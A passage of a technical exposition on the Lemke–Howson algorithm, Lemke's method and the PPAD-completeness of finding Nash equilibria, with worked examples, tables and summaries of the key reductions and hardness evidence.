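| (1, 0) | 2, 3 | (1/2, 0) | 1, 4 | Both Italian |
| (0, 1/2) | 1, 4 | (0, 1) | 2, 3 | Both Thai |
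| (1, 1/2) | 3, 4 | (1/2, 1) | 1, 2 | Mixed equilibrium |

Each row of the table has all four labels, and no other combination of vertices does.

### Dropping and picking up labels

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start at (0, 0) and choose a label k to drop. Leave the facet with that label along the edge that keeps all the other labels.
2. The edge ends at a vertex on a new facet. If the new facet has label k, stop, because the pair has all its labels again.
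3. Otherwise the other polytope's current vertex already has the new label. Drop the duplicate there, again along the edge that keeps the other labels, and go back to step 2.

The only free choice is k. In the restaurant game, dropping label 1 moves x′ from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which picks up label 3. Since y′ = (0, 0) also has label 3, y′ drops it and moves to (1/2, 0). This picks up label 1, so the algorithm stops at the equilibrium in which both players choose Italian. Dropping label 2 first also takes two moves and leads to the equilibrium in which both choose Thai. Label 3 gives the same result as label 1, and label 4 the same as label 2, so no choice of k leads from (0, 0) to the mixed equilibrium.

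The algorithm can also start at an equilibrium it has already found. From x′ = (1, 0), y′ = (1/2, 0), dropping label 2 moves x′ to (1, 1/2) and picks up label 4. Then y′ drops label 4, moves to (1/2, 1) and picks up label 2, which gives the mixed equilibrium.

A computer doesn't need a list of the vertices. It stores the slacks as linear functions of the other variables:

r = **1** − Ay′ and s = **1** − Bᵀx′.

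The variables on the left are called basic, and those on the right, which are all zero at the current vertex, are non-basic. To leave a facet, the algorithm increases one non-basic variable until some basic variable falls to zero. The two then swap roles, which is called a pivot. The next variable to increase is the complement of the one that has just reached zero. For example, if the slack of column j has reached zero, the algorithm increases y′ⱼ next.

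*Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* has a 3×2 example with a longer path, with A = [[3, 3], [2, 5], [0, 6]] and B = [[3, 2], [2, 4], [3, 0]]. The rows have labels 1 to 3 and the columns 4 and 5. Suppose the algorithm drops label 2:

- It increases x′₂. The columns' slacks are 1 − 2x′₂ and 1 − 4x′₂, so the second column's reaches zero first, at x′₂ = 1/4, and the algorithm picks up label 5.
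- It increases y′₂. The third row's slack, 1 − 6y′₂, reaches zero first, at y′₂ = 1/6, which adds label 3.
- It increases x′₃ until the first column's slack reaches zero at x′₃ = 1/6, which adds label 4.
- It increases y′₁ until the second row's slack reaches zero at y′₁ = 1/12, which brings back label 2.

The result is x = (0, 3/5, 2/5) and y = (1/3, 2/3), so in some games the algorithm reaches a mixed equilibrium from (0, 0). If the payoffs are integers, a program can carry out every pivot in integer arithmetic, without rounding errors.

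### Why the path ends, and why the number of equilibria is odd

In a nondegenerate game, no point of P has more than m labels and no point of Q has more than n. Each choice of dropped label k defines a graph whose nodes are the pairs of vertices, one from P and one from Q, that together have every label except possibly k. An edge joins two pairs if a single move leads from one to the other.

A pair with all labels has exactly one neighbour, because the only permitted move is to drop label k. A pair without label k has exactly one duplicate label, which can be dropped in either polytope, so it has two neighbours. The path therefore cannot branch. It also cannot return to an earlier pair, because that pair would need a third neighbour, or a second if it were (0, 0). The number of vertices is finite, so the path must end, and it can end only at another pair with all labels, which is an equilibrium.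 This proves, without Brouwer's theorem, that every nondegenerate two-player game has an equilibrium.

The same graph shows that the number of Nash equilibria is odd. It consists of separate paths and perhaps some closed loops that the algorithm never enters. The ends of the paths are the fully labelled pairs, and every path has two ends, so the number of these pairs is even. One of them is the artificial equilibrium, and the rest are the Nash equilibria. The counts of 3 for the restaurant game and 2ⁿ − 1 for the n×n coordination game are both odd, as expected. Savani and von Stengel (2004) point out in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game* that a directed argument of this type places the two-player problem in PPAD.

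Shapley found in 1974 that the paths have a direction. The index of a fully labelled pair is the sign of a determinant, adjusted so that the artificial equilibrium has index −1. The columns of the matrix are the normal vectors of the pair's facets, in the order of their labels. Each pivot replaces one column and reverses the sign. If the new label is a duplicate, swapping two columns restores the order of the labels and reverses the sign again. After the last pivot no swap is needed, so the two ends of a path have opposite indices, whichever label was dropped.

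Every path from (0, 0) therefore ends at an equilibrium with index +1. In the restaurant game, the two pure equilibria have index +1. A path joins one of them to the mixed equilibrium, so the mixed equilibrium has index −1 and no path from (0, 0) can reach it. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) proves that finding an equilibrium with index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class related to PPAD in which only the far end of a directed path counts as a solution.

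Restarting from known equilibria with other labels doesn't always find the remaining equilibria. Shapley gave a 3×3 example, due to Robert Wilson, in which all six labels lead from (0, 0) to the same equilibrium. The algorithm's paths connect the other two equilibria only to each other.

### Degenerate games

In a degenerate game, two slacks can reach zero at the same time, and the path is then no longer unique. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose their first option and 1 otherwise, so that A = B = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. The game has exactly two equilibria, one where both players choose their first option and one where both choose their second. The game is degenerate because, in the second equilibrium, each player has two best responses to the other's pure strategy.

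Dropping label 2 increases x′₂ to 1, where the slacks of the two columns, both equal to 1 − x′₂, reach zero together. If the algorithm treats label 3 as the new one, it ends at the equilibrium in which both players choose their first action. If it treats label 4 as the new one, there is another tie, between labels 1 and 2, and choosing label 2 ends the path with both players choosing their second action. Here either choice gives an equilibrium, but arbitrary choices can lead the algorithm back to a vertex it has already visited, since the proof that this cannot happen requires each next step to be unique.

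The lexicographic rule breaks ties consistently by treating the right-hand sides of the inequalities as 1 + ε, 1 + ε², 1 + ε³ and so on, instead of 1, for a tiny positive ε. In the example, the limits on x′₂ become 1 + ε³ and 1 + ε⁴, so label 4 arrives first. The limits on y′₂ become 1 + ε and 1 + ε², so label 2 arrives next and the algorithm stops. The program doesn't need a value for ε, because it can compare the coefficients of successive powers of ε. With this rule, the algorithm reaches an equilibrium in every two-player game.

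The perturbation also explains why the number of equilibria is even. The perturbed problem has three, but two of them merge as ε shrinks to zero. Other degenerate games have infinitely many equilibria, and the algorithm finds one of them.

### Lemke's method for general problems

For a general LCP, let w = Mz + q be the vector of slacks. If q has no negative entries, z = 0 is a solution. Otherwise z = 0 violates some inequalities, so Lemke's method adds an auxiliary variable t, multiplied by a vector c with positive entries, called the covering vector:

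w = Mz + q + tc.

At z = 0, a large enough t makes every wᵢ non-negative. The method lowers t until some wᵢ reaches zero, then increases its complement zᵢ. From there it follows the Lemke–Howson rule, increasing the complement of the variable that has just reached zero, until t reaches zero and the original problem is solved.

For M = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], q = (−5, −6) and c = (1, 1), w₂ reaches zero at t = 6, so z₂ increases. At z₂ = 1 and t = 4, w₁ reaches zero, so z₁ increases. At z₁ = 4/3 and z₂ = 7/3, t reaches zero.

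The path cannot cycle, for the same reason as before, but it may not end at a solution. In the Lemke–Howson algorithm, every edge leads to another vertex because P and Q are bounded. The feasible set of a general LCP may be unbounded, in which case a variable may increase indefinitely without any basic variable reaching zero, an outcome called ray termination.

Ray termination means different things for different matrices M, and several classes of matrix are relevant here:

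- M is copositive if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every z ≥ 0.
- M is copositive-plus if it is copositive and, whenever z ≥ 0 and zᵀMz = 0, also (M + Mᵀ)z = 0.
- M is an L-matrix if it passes two tests. For every q with only positive entries, z = 0 must be the only solution of the LCP. And for every non-zero z ≥ 0 with Mz ≥ 0 and zᵀMz = 0, there must be a non-zero z* ≥ 0 with −Mᵀz* ≥ 0, such that z* is positive only where z is and −Mᵀz* only where Mz is.

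Every copositive-plus matrix is an L-matrix. If M is an L-matrix, Lemke's method ends on a ray only if no z ≥ 0 satisfies Mz + q ≥ 0, in which case the LCP has no solution. Kim (2017), in *Algorithms and Interfaces for Structured Variational Inequalities and Their Extensions*, states these results with an arbitrary polyhedral set in place of z ≥ 0.

### Why the theorem does not cover games

On the shorter problem, Lemke's method would stop at once at the artificial equilibrium. A version with costs avoids this. Subtract all payoffs from a large constant, so that the players minimise positive costs, given by matrices C for the row player and D for the column player. After rescaling, the conditions are:

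- 0 ≤ x′ ⊥ Cy′ − **1** ≥ 0;
- 0 ≤ y′ ⊥ Dᵀx′ − **1** ≥ 0.

Now z = 0 violates every inequality, and all solutions are equilibria. The matrix M has C and Dᵀ as its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere, so with z = (x′, y′),

zᵀMz = x′ᵀ(C + D)y′.

Every term in this sum is non-negative, so M is copositive. It is not copositive-plus, because for y′ = 0 and any non-zero x′ ≥ 0 the sum is zero, but (M + Mᵀ)z contains the positive block (C + D)ᵀx′. M is not an L-matrix either, because for the same z, any permitted z* also has y′ = 0, so −Mᵀz* contains the negative block −Cᵀx′, where x′ is now the corresponding part of z*.

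This gap matters in the restaurant game. Subtracting the payoffs from 3 gives C = [[1, 3], [3, 2]] and D = [[2, 3], [3, 1]]. With the covering vector (1, 2, 2, 2), the method lowers t to 1, where w₁ reaches zero, and then increases x′₁. The other slacks are w₂ = 1, w₃ = 1 + 2x′₁ and w₄ = 1 + 3x′₁. None of them falls and t stays at 1, so the method ends on a ray at its first step without finding any of the game's three equilibria. The same happens in every game in this form, with any positive covering vector, because the first strategy variable to increase belongs to one player and only raises the other player's slacks.

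Other formulations and covering vectors can avoid this. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman derived a covering vector from a starting pair of mixed strategies. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* describes how the method then follows a path of best responses until the weight on the starting pair reaches zero.

### Keeping the strategies in a bounded set

An affine variational inequality is the problem of finding a point z in a polyhedral set K such that (Mz + q)·(z̃ − z) ≥ 0 for every z̃ in K. For a two-player game, K is the set of all pairs of mixed strategies, q is zero, and M has −A and −Bᵀ as its off-diagonal blocks. The condition then means that neither player can gain by switching strategies. This format does not need the variables u and v.

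Cao and Ferris devised a pivoting method for such problems, and Kim's solver PathAVI extends it. Kim proves that if M passes the first L-matrix test and a method of this type ends on a ray, the ray has a non-zero direction in which K extends to infinity. A set of mixed strategies is bounded, so it has no such direction. Every M therefore passes the L-matrix tests, the method cannot end on a ray, and it finds an equilibrium for any A and B.

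The MCP with u and v describes the same equilibria but lacks this guarantee. Its variables range over an unbounded set, and Kim's theorem requires the block of M for the free variables to be invertible. Here the free variables are u and v, and their block is zero.

In a game, the pivoting starts from a pair of pure strategies, adds a bonus proportional to t to the payoff of each, large enough to make the pair an equilibrium, and then reduces t. Suppose Alice starts with Italian, with bonus t, and Bob with Thai, with bonus 2t. When t falls to 1, Alice's Italian and Thai both earn 1, so she can switch to Thai. Thai remains Bob's best response, and t can then fall to zero with both choosing Thai. The Lemke–Howson path can also be interpreted as a continuous deformation of the game. *Nash equilibria in semidefinite games and Lemke-Howson paths* (2025) uses this interpretation to extend the path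 to games whose strategies are matrices.

Kim also shows that the worst-case limit on the number of pivots is never higher for the bounded formulation than for the MCP. This limit is the number of non-empty faces of the feasible set. For two-player games, it is (2ᵐ − 1)(2ⁿ − 1) for the bounded formulation, whose feasible set is the pairs of mixed strategies, and 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ for the MCP. The first number is also the number of support pairs. The improvement is tiny, since with ten strategies each the limits are 1,046,529 and 1,048,576. For games, the bounded formulation mainly adds the guarantee.

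Kim tested this on five problems over bounded sets, using random matrices with negative eigenvalues. None of the problems was a bimatrix game. PathAVI solved all five. PATH, applied to the MCP form, failed on three and needed 10 and 35 times as many iterations as PathAVI on the other two.

### Games on which every path is exponentially long

The path is guaranteed to end, but it can take exponentially many pivots. In *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (2006), Savani and von Stengel constructed games on which this happens whichever label the Lemke–Howson algorithm drops first.

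Their construction uses dual cyclic polytopes, whose vertices have a simple description in any dimension. Take an even dimension d and 2d facets, and write each vertex as a string of 2d bits, where bit k is 1 if the vertex lies on facet k. A string represents a vertex exactly when it contains d ones and, reading the string as a circle, every block of consecutive ones has even length. For d = 4, 01101100 is a vertex and 01110100 is not. Leaving a facet turns a 1 into a 0, and the even-length rule then determines which 0 becomes a 1.

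In the hard games, both players have d strategies and both P and Q are polytopes of this type. Facet k of P has label k. On Q, labels 1 and d keep their places and the others swap in neighbouring pairs, from 2 with 3 up to d − 2 with d − 1, and from d + 1 with d + 2 up to 2d − 1 with 2d. The game has only one equilibrium, in which both players use all their strategies, so all 2d paths from (0, 0) lead to it.

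For d = 4, dropping label 1 changes the vertex of P from 11110000 to 01111000 and picks up label 5. On Q, label 5 belongs to the sixth facet, so 00001111 becomes 00011011 and picks up label 4. The path continues in this way for 20 pivots.

Savani and von Stengel showed that the long paths contain copies of the paths for d − 2. Let aₙ be the number of vertex pairs on the path for label 1 when d = 2n, and let bₙ and cₙ be the numbers on its two parts. Then:

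- aₙ = bₙ + cₙ;
- bₙ = aₙ₋₁ + cₙ₋₁;
- cₙ = aₙ₋₁ + bₙ.

Starting from b₁ = 2, c₁ = 3 and a₁ = 5, the sequence continues with 8, 13 and 21, the Fibonacci numbers. The longest path therefore grows in proportion to 2.06ᵈ. The paths for other labels consist of shorter pieces, but even the shortest grows in proportion to 1.43ᵈ. Their formulas give these numbers of pivots:

| Strategies per player | Longest path | Shortest path |
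|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 88 | 16 |
| 8 | 376 | 40 |
| 12 | 6,764 | 176 |
| 20 | 2,178,308 | 3,192 |
| 40 | about 4.1 × 10¹² | 4,356,616 |

These square games are easy for support enumeration, which can test the full supports first. Savani and von Stengel therefore also built games with d rows and 2d columns, in which the row player uses every row in equilibrium and the column player uses d columns. Only a small fraction of the sets of d columns give an equilibrium, and shuffling the columns hides them. For d = 40, a search over supports tests about 400 million sets on average, and the shortest Lemke–Howson path has 4,356,616 pivots. The games are hard only for general methods, because someone who knew the construction, but not the shuffle, could find an equilibrium in 2d + 1 specially chosen pivots.

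In 1994 Morris found exponentially long paths for a variant of the Lemke–Howson algorithm that looks for symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. The ordinary algorithm solves Morris's games in two or three pivots because it finds equilibria that are not symmetric. McLennan and Tourky, in *Imitation Games and Computation*, showed that the variant is the same as the ordinary algorithm on an "imitation game", in which the column player earns 1 for matching the row player's choice and 0 otherwise. Morris's games therefore yield imitation games with long Lemke–Howson paths, though these paths are shorter than Savani and von Stengel's, and support enumeration solves the imitation games easily.

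The hard games show that the Lemke–Howson algorithm does not run in polynomial time, but they don't rule out other algorithms. Savani and von Stengel left open whether Lemke's method with a randomly chosen covering vector would solve their games quickly on average. A fast way to find the equilibrium at the end of a specified Lemke–Howson path is much less likely to exist, because that problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Unit Vector Games*, and so at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

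## Why finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete

Nobody knows how to prove directly that every algorithm is slow on some general-sum games, so complexity theorists compare problems with each other. Problem X reduces to problem Y if one fast procedure turns every instance of X into an instance of Y, and another turns any solution of that instance back into a solution of the original. A fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it.

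### Why NP-completeness does not fit

The best-known class is NP, which contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Its standard example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, and most researchers believe that it has no polynomial-time algorithm, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP.

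An equilibrium of a two-player game is also easy to check, but a formula may have no solution, whereas a game always has an equilibrium. Goldberg gives an argument by Megiddo that this difference makes satisfiability unlikely to reduce to finding an equilibrium. Such a reduction would need one procedure that turns a formula into a game and another that turns any equilibrium of that game into a satisfying assignment or the answer "no assignment exists". If the formula had no solution, the equilibrium would be a short proof of that, because anyone could rebuild the game, check the equilibrium and repeat the translation. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, which complexity theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP.

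The obstacle to NP-completeness does not apply to questions whose answer can be "no". Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, note that finding an equilibrium with a special property, such as the best total payoff, is typically NP-complete. Gilboa and Zemel proved results of this kind in 1989, including one for whether a game has a second equilibrium.

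In 2003 Conitzer and Sandholm found a single construction that covers both cases. It turns a formula with n variables into a symmetric game in which each player names a literal (a variable or its negation), a variable, a clause of the formula, or a fallback move. Both players choosing the fallback is always an equilibrium, with payoff 0. If some assignment satisfies the formula, there is another equilibrium in which both players randomise evenly over the n literals that the assignment makes true, and each earns 1. Naming a clause instead gives a payoff of 2 if the other player's literal is not in the clause and 2 − n if it is. If the clause contains k of the n true literals, the average payoff is 2 − k, so a player gains by naming a clause only when k = 0, meaning the assignment does not satisfy that clause. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that every equilibrium except the fallback comes from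 a satisfying assignment. Deciding whether the game has an equilibrium with a total payoff of 2, or whether it has a second equilibrium, is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

A complementarity solver may return an equilibrium, but showing that it is the best or only one is a separate NP-hard problem.

### End-of-the-Line

Megiddo and Papadimitriou gave the name TFNP to the search problems whose solutions always exist and are easy to check. TFNP has no known complete problem. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of the 2005 proof, attributes this to the definition of TFNP, because no algorithm can decide whether a given checking procedure accepts some solution for every input. Papadimitriou therefore grouped the problems by the reason a solution exists. For PPAD, the reason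 is that a directed path with a known start must also have an end.

The problem that defines the class is End-of-the-Line. Its input is a pair of Boolean circuits, S (for successor) and P (for predecessor), each of which takes n bits and returns n bits. They satisfy P(0ⁿ) = 0ⁿ and S(0ⁿ) ≠ 0ⁿ, where 0ⁿ is the string of n zeros. The task is to find a string x for which at least one of these holds:

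- P(S(x)) ≠ x;
- S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0ⁿ.

The circuits describe a directed graph whose vertices are the 2ⁿ bit strings. An edge leads from x to a different string y if S(x) = y and P(y) = x, so both circuits must agree on it. Each vertex has at most one edge in and one edge out. The string 0ⁿ has no edge in, and a solution is any other end of a path: a sink, where a path stops, or a source other than 0ⁿ, where one starts. (If 0ⁿ has no edge out, it is itself a solution.)

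Here is an instance with n = 3:

| x | S(x) | P(x) | Position in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | Known start |
| 001 | 100 | 100 | On a loop with 100 |
| 010 | 011 | 010 | Source, a solution |
| 011 | 011 | 010 | Sink, a solution |
| 100 | 001 | 001 | On a loop with 001 |
| 101 | 110 | 000 | Middle of a path |
| 110 | 110 | 101 | Sink, a solution |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | Isolated |

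The path from 000 runs through 101 to 110. At 110, S returns 110 and P(110) = 101, so the first condition holds. The path from 010 to 011 adds two more solutions, though nobody starting at 000 would ever meet them. The task accepts any of the three. (Insisting on the end of the path that starts at 0ⁿ makes the problem PSPACE-hard.)

The table is short enough to read with three bits, but with 100 bits it would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, while the two circuits might have only a few thousand gates. Following the path takes one evaluation of each circuit per step, but the path can pass through nearly all the vertices.

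PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. It lies between P and NP, in that P = NP would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time. The related class PPADS, in which only sinks count as solutions, appears to be larger.

### Why equilibria belong to PPAD

For two players, the Lemke–Howson graph for any one dropped label has the form that PPAD requires. A bit string records which variables are basic, one pivot computes a neighbour, and Shapley's orientation of the paths determines which neighbour is the successor. Strings that describe no vertex pair of the graph become isolated vertices, the artificial equilibrium serves as 0ⁿ, and the lexicographic rule handles degenerate games. Every solution is then an equilibrium.

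Sources also count as solutions to End-of-the-Line, so the mixed equilibrium of the restaurant game is a solution even though the algorithm cannot reach it from the artificial equilibrium.

For three or more players, the task in PPAD is to find an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε as part of the input. The paths come from Sperner's lemma, which also proves Brouwer's theorem. Suppose a triangle is divided into small triangles, and each corner of a small triangle is coloured 0, 1 or 2. The three outer corners have different colours, and every corner on an outer side has one of the two colours at that side's ends. The lemma guarantees that at least one small triangle has all three colours.

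In the proof, an edge with one end coloured 0 and the other coloured 1 is a door. A triangle coloured 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1 has two doors, a triangle with all three colours has one, and any other triangle has none. A path that enters a triangle through one door can therefore leave through another, unless the triangle has all three colours. Goldberg adds a row of triangles along one outer side so that only one door leads in from outside, and directs each crossing so that colour 0 is on the left. The paths then form an End-of-the-Line graph whose known start is the outside.

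We can find an equilibrium by colouring each grid point by the direction in which Nash's map moves it, then looking for a small triangle with all three colours. The map moves the corners of such a triangle in conflicting directions. Since the map is continuous, it can hardly move any point in the triangle, so regrets there are small. The same argument applies in more dimensions to games with more strategies.

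### From a line to a Brouwer function

Membership in PPAD shows only that finding an equilibrium is no harder than finding an end of a line. The converse is much harder to prove, because it requires encoding an arbitrary line in a game so that any equilibrium gives an end of the line. The 2005 proof by Daskalakis and colleagues does this in stages, first turning the line into a continuous function from a cube to itself.

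Cut the unit cube into 2ᵐ small cubes (cubelets) along each side, where m = n + 3. The function moves the centre of each cubelet by a tiny amount in one of four ways, which serve as its colour:

- colour 1 moves it by (α, 0, 0);
- colour 2 moves it by (0, α, 0);
- colour 3 moves it by (0, 0, α);
- colour 0 moves it by (−α, −α, −α).

The function interpolates between the centres. The four movements can cancel only if all four are present, so fixed points occur only near a panchromatic vertex, a corner where cubelets of all four colours meet.

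The colours must be chosen so that such vertices occur exactly at the ends of the lines. Daskalakis and colleagues run a thin path through the cube for every path of the graph. In the example, the cube has 64 cubelets per side. Measured in cubelets, the route for the edge from 000 to 101 starts at (2, 2, 2) and passes through (6, 2, 2), (6, 2, 61), (2, 2, 61), (2, 6, 61), (42, 6, 61) and (42, 6, 2) to (42, 2, 2), where the segment for 101 begins. The 42 is 8 × 5 + 2, since 101 is 5 in binary. Different paths stay at least four cubelets apart. The construction uses three dimensions because the paths would have to cross in a square, though Chen and Deng later found a way to use only two.

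The four cubelets around each piece of the path get colours 1, 2, 3 and 3, forming a tube. Cubelets away from the path get colour 0, except on the boundary of the cube. At a point in the middle of the path, all eight surrounding cubelets belong to the tube, so colour 0 is missing. The tube stops where the path stops, so all four colours meet there, except at the known start, where the tube joins the colours of the boundary. A circuit can compute any cubelet's colour quickly, because the coordinates of a piece determine which vertices it belongs to, and evaluating S and P then shows whether the edge exists.

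### A circuit that feeds back into itself

The next stage builds a network that computes this function and feeds the result back into its input. The input is a point (x, y, z) in the cube. The network extracts the binary digits of x, y and z, passes them to the colouring circuit, and adds the resulting movement to the point. Because the output must equal the input, the values are consistent only where the movement is approximately zero. Chen, Deng and Teng call a network like this, with approximate gates and cycles, a generalized circuit.

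Extracting binary digits takes only comparisons and subtractions. For example, x = 0.7 exceeds 1/2, so the first digit is 1, and subtracting 1/2 leaves 0.2. This is below 1/4, so the second digit is 0. It exceeds 1/8, so the third digit is 1. With eight cubelets per side, the point therefore lies in cubelet 101 in binary, or 5, which covers 0.625 to 0.75.

### Games that add and compare

A player with two strategies, 0 and 1, represents each number in the network, and the number is the probability that the player chooses 1. Each player's payoffs depend only on a few neighbours, which makes this a graphical game. Small groups of players, called gadgets, do the arithmetic.

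The addition gadget has input players a and b, an output player d, and a helper c. Write p for each player's probability of playing 1. The payoffs are:

- if c plays 0, c earns 1 for each of a and b that plays 1, so p(a) + p(b) on average;
- if c plays 1, c earns 1 when d plays 1, so p(d) on average;
- d earns 1 for playing differently from c, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose p(a) = 0.3 and p(b) = 0.4. If p(d) were 0.8, c would earn 0.8 from strategy 1 and 0.7 from strategy 0, and so would always play 1. Then d would always play 0, which contradicts p(d) = 0.8. If p(d) were 0.6, c would always play 0 and d would always play 1, another contradiction. So p(d) must be 0.7, which makes c indifferent, and c plays each strategy half the time to keep d indifferent. If the inputs are 0.7 and 0.6, c always plays 0 because p(d) cannot reach 1.3, so d always plays 1 and the output is 1. When players may use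 strategies within ε of a best response, the output is correct to within ε.

Changing c's payoff from strategy 0 changes the operation the gadget performs. If that payoff is 1 when a and b both play 1 and 0 otherwise, its expected value is p(a)p(b), so the gadget multiplies. For example, inputs of 0.3 and 0.4 give 0.12.

Comparison doesn't require a helper player. Player d earns p(a) on average from playing 0 and p(b) from playing 1, so d plays 1 if p(a) < p(b) and 0 if p(a) > p(b). Logic gates are similar. For "or", the output player earns 1/2 for playing 0, and for playing 1 earns 1 if at least one input player plays 1 and 0 otherwise.

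### Brittle comparisons and their repair

If p(a) = p(b), the comparison player is indifferent and may play 1 with any probability. Daskalakis and colleagues call the gadget brittle for this reason, and no other design can avoid the problem. Suppose a comparison gadget always returned 0 in a tie. Fix p(b) at 1/2 and let the other input, a, be a copy of the output d. If p(a) is below 1/2, the output is 1, so p(a) = 1. If p(a) is 1/2 or more, the output is 0, so p(a) = 0. Both cases are contradictory, so this game would have no equilibrium, contrary to Nash's theorem. With the brittle gadget, the game has an equilibrium at p(a) = p(b) = 1/2.

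Ties occur when x, y or z lies on the boundary between two cubelets. The "digits" may then be numbers such as 0.37, the colouring circuit can return anything, and the network may settle at a point that is not a fixed point of the function. To prevent this, the proof computes the movement at each point of a nearby 41 × 41 × 41 grid with spacing α and averages the 68,921 results. Comparisons fail only in a zone around each boundary that is much narrower than α, so in each direction at most one of the 41 positions falls inside such a zone. Therefore at most 3 × 41² = 5,043 points can give meaningless results, and at least 63,878 give one of the four proper movements.

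When the network is consistent, the average must be close to zero. The good points' movements must therefore nearly cancel, even if every bad point pushes in the worst direction. This requires all four colours. Without colour 0, for example, nothing moves the point back, and without colour 1, nothing offsets colour 0's movement in the first direction. So the point lies next to a panchromatic vertex, which gives an end of a line.

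### From many players to two

The result is a graphical game with a huge number of players, which the reduction must still convert into a normal-form game with few players. Each new player represents a group of the old players and divides their own probability among the group's members. The new players also play a high-stakes version of matching pennies, which forces them to give every member an almost equal share.

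Daskalakis and colleagues completed the proof for four players in September 2005. They conjectured that three players would be equally hard, but believed that two-player games had a polynomial-time algorithm. Within weeks, Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, proved the three-player case. Later that year, Chen and Deng proved in *Settling the Complexity of 2-Player Nash-Equilibrium* (2005) that the problem is PPAD-complete even for two players.

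Chen and Deng reduce directly to a two-player game, without the graphical game. Player 1's nodes store the numbers, and player 2's nodes are the helpers. Each player has K nodes with two strategies per node. In the matching-pennies part, player 1 gets a large payoff M and player 2 gets −M when their nodes match. This keeps the probability of each node close to 1/K, and the number stored in a node is the probability of its second strategy. The gadgets add payoffs between 0 and 1 to the matching-pennies payoffs. Expected payoffs in a two-player game are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so no gadget of this kind can multiply two stored numbers. The colouring circuit needs only logic gates, so multiplication by constants is enough for the proof.

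These hard games are therefore zero-sum games with tiny additions. If both players randomise evenly over their nodes, neither player's regret exceeds 1, which is about 1/(2M) when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Since M is exponentially large, these games are hard only when ε is exponentially small. Chen, Deng and Teng then showed that the problem remains PPAD-complete even when ε shrinks only as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. The case of a fixed constant ε requires generalized circuits whose gates may err by a constant.

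Economists use Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour, and Daskalakis and colleagues cite the completeness result to object that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". Whether this follows depends on which games markets produce, because PPAD-completeness concerns the hardest games and the ones in the proof are highly artificial.

### Exact equilibria with three or more players

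Chen and Deng's theorem for two players covers exact equilibria. With more players, exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities, so the theorems for three and four players concern ε-Nash equilibria. A small ε does not guarantee that an exact equilibrium is nearby. If one strategy always gives a payoff of 1 and another always gives 0.999999, a player who always chooses the second has a regret of only 0.000001, but the only equilibrium strategy is the first.

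Etessami and Yannakakis introduced FIXP for the exact problem, as the class of problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Nash's map is such a function, since each gᵢ is the maximum of zero and a payoff difference. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) summarises their central result as the FIXP-completeness of finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game. If the functions may multiply only by constants, the class shrinks to PPAD, which fits the two-player case, where finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

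According to Roughgarden, finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players appears to be strictly harder than any problem in PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that even finding a point within a given distance of an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with an integer, a problem not known to be in NP. A numerical solver for a three-player game can therefore certify small regret, but usually not closeness to a true equilibrium.

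### How strong is the evidence that PPAD is hard?

No one has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, and such a proof would also settle P versus NP. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and, hours later, OpenAI gave different proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. P versus NP remains unsolved, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-completeness, partly because researchers know only a handful of PPAD-complete problems and thousands of NP-complete ones. He argues for hardness on the grounds that End-of-the-Line allows arbitrary circuits, which seem hard to analyse.

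The oldest evidence of hardness concerns algorithms that treat the circuits S and P as black boxes, which they can query only for the neighbours of a vertex. If the line visits vertices in random order, polynomially many queries reveal a negligible part of it. In 1989 Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved an exponential lower bound on queries for Brouwer fixed points. These bounds hold without any assumption, but they do not apply to algorithms that read the circuits or the payoff tables built from them.

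Cryptography closes part of this gap. Consider a long computation in which every step needs the result of the last, such as squaring a number repeatedly modulo a product of two large secret primes. Give each intermediate result a short proof that it is the correct value after that many steps. The results then form a line that anyone can follow and check, and its end is the final value. If nobody can reach that value quickly or forge a proof, nobody can solve End-of-the-Line quickly. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, trace the work in this area:

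- In 2015 Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen derived the hardness of PPAD from a very strong assumption, that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that equivalent programs become indistinguishable.
- Later papers replaced it with more standard assumptions, including the difficulty of solving linear equations with small random errors and of the Diffie–Hellman problem behind much public-key encryption.
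- In 2026 Choudhuri derived it from the difficulty of finding short integer solutions to certain linear equations, without relying on public-key encryption.

A polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games would refute all these assumptions. The assumptions imply that the problem is hard on average, for instances that a program can generate, which is stronger than worst-case hardness.

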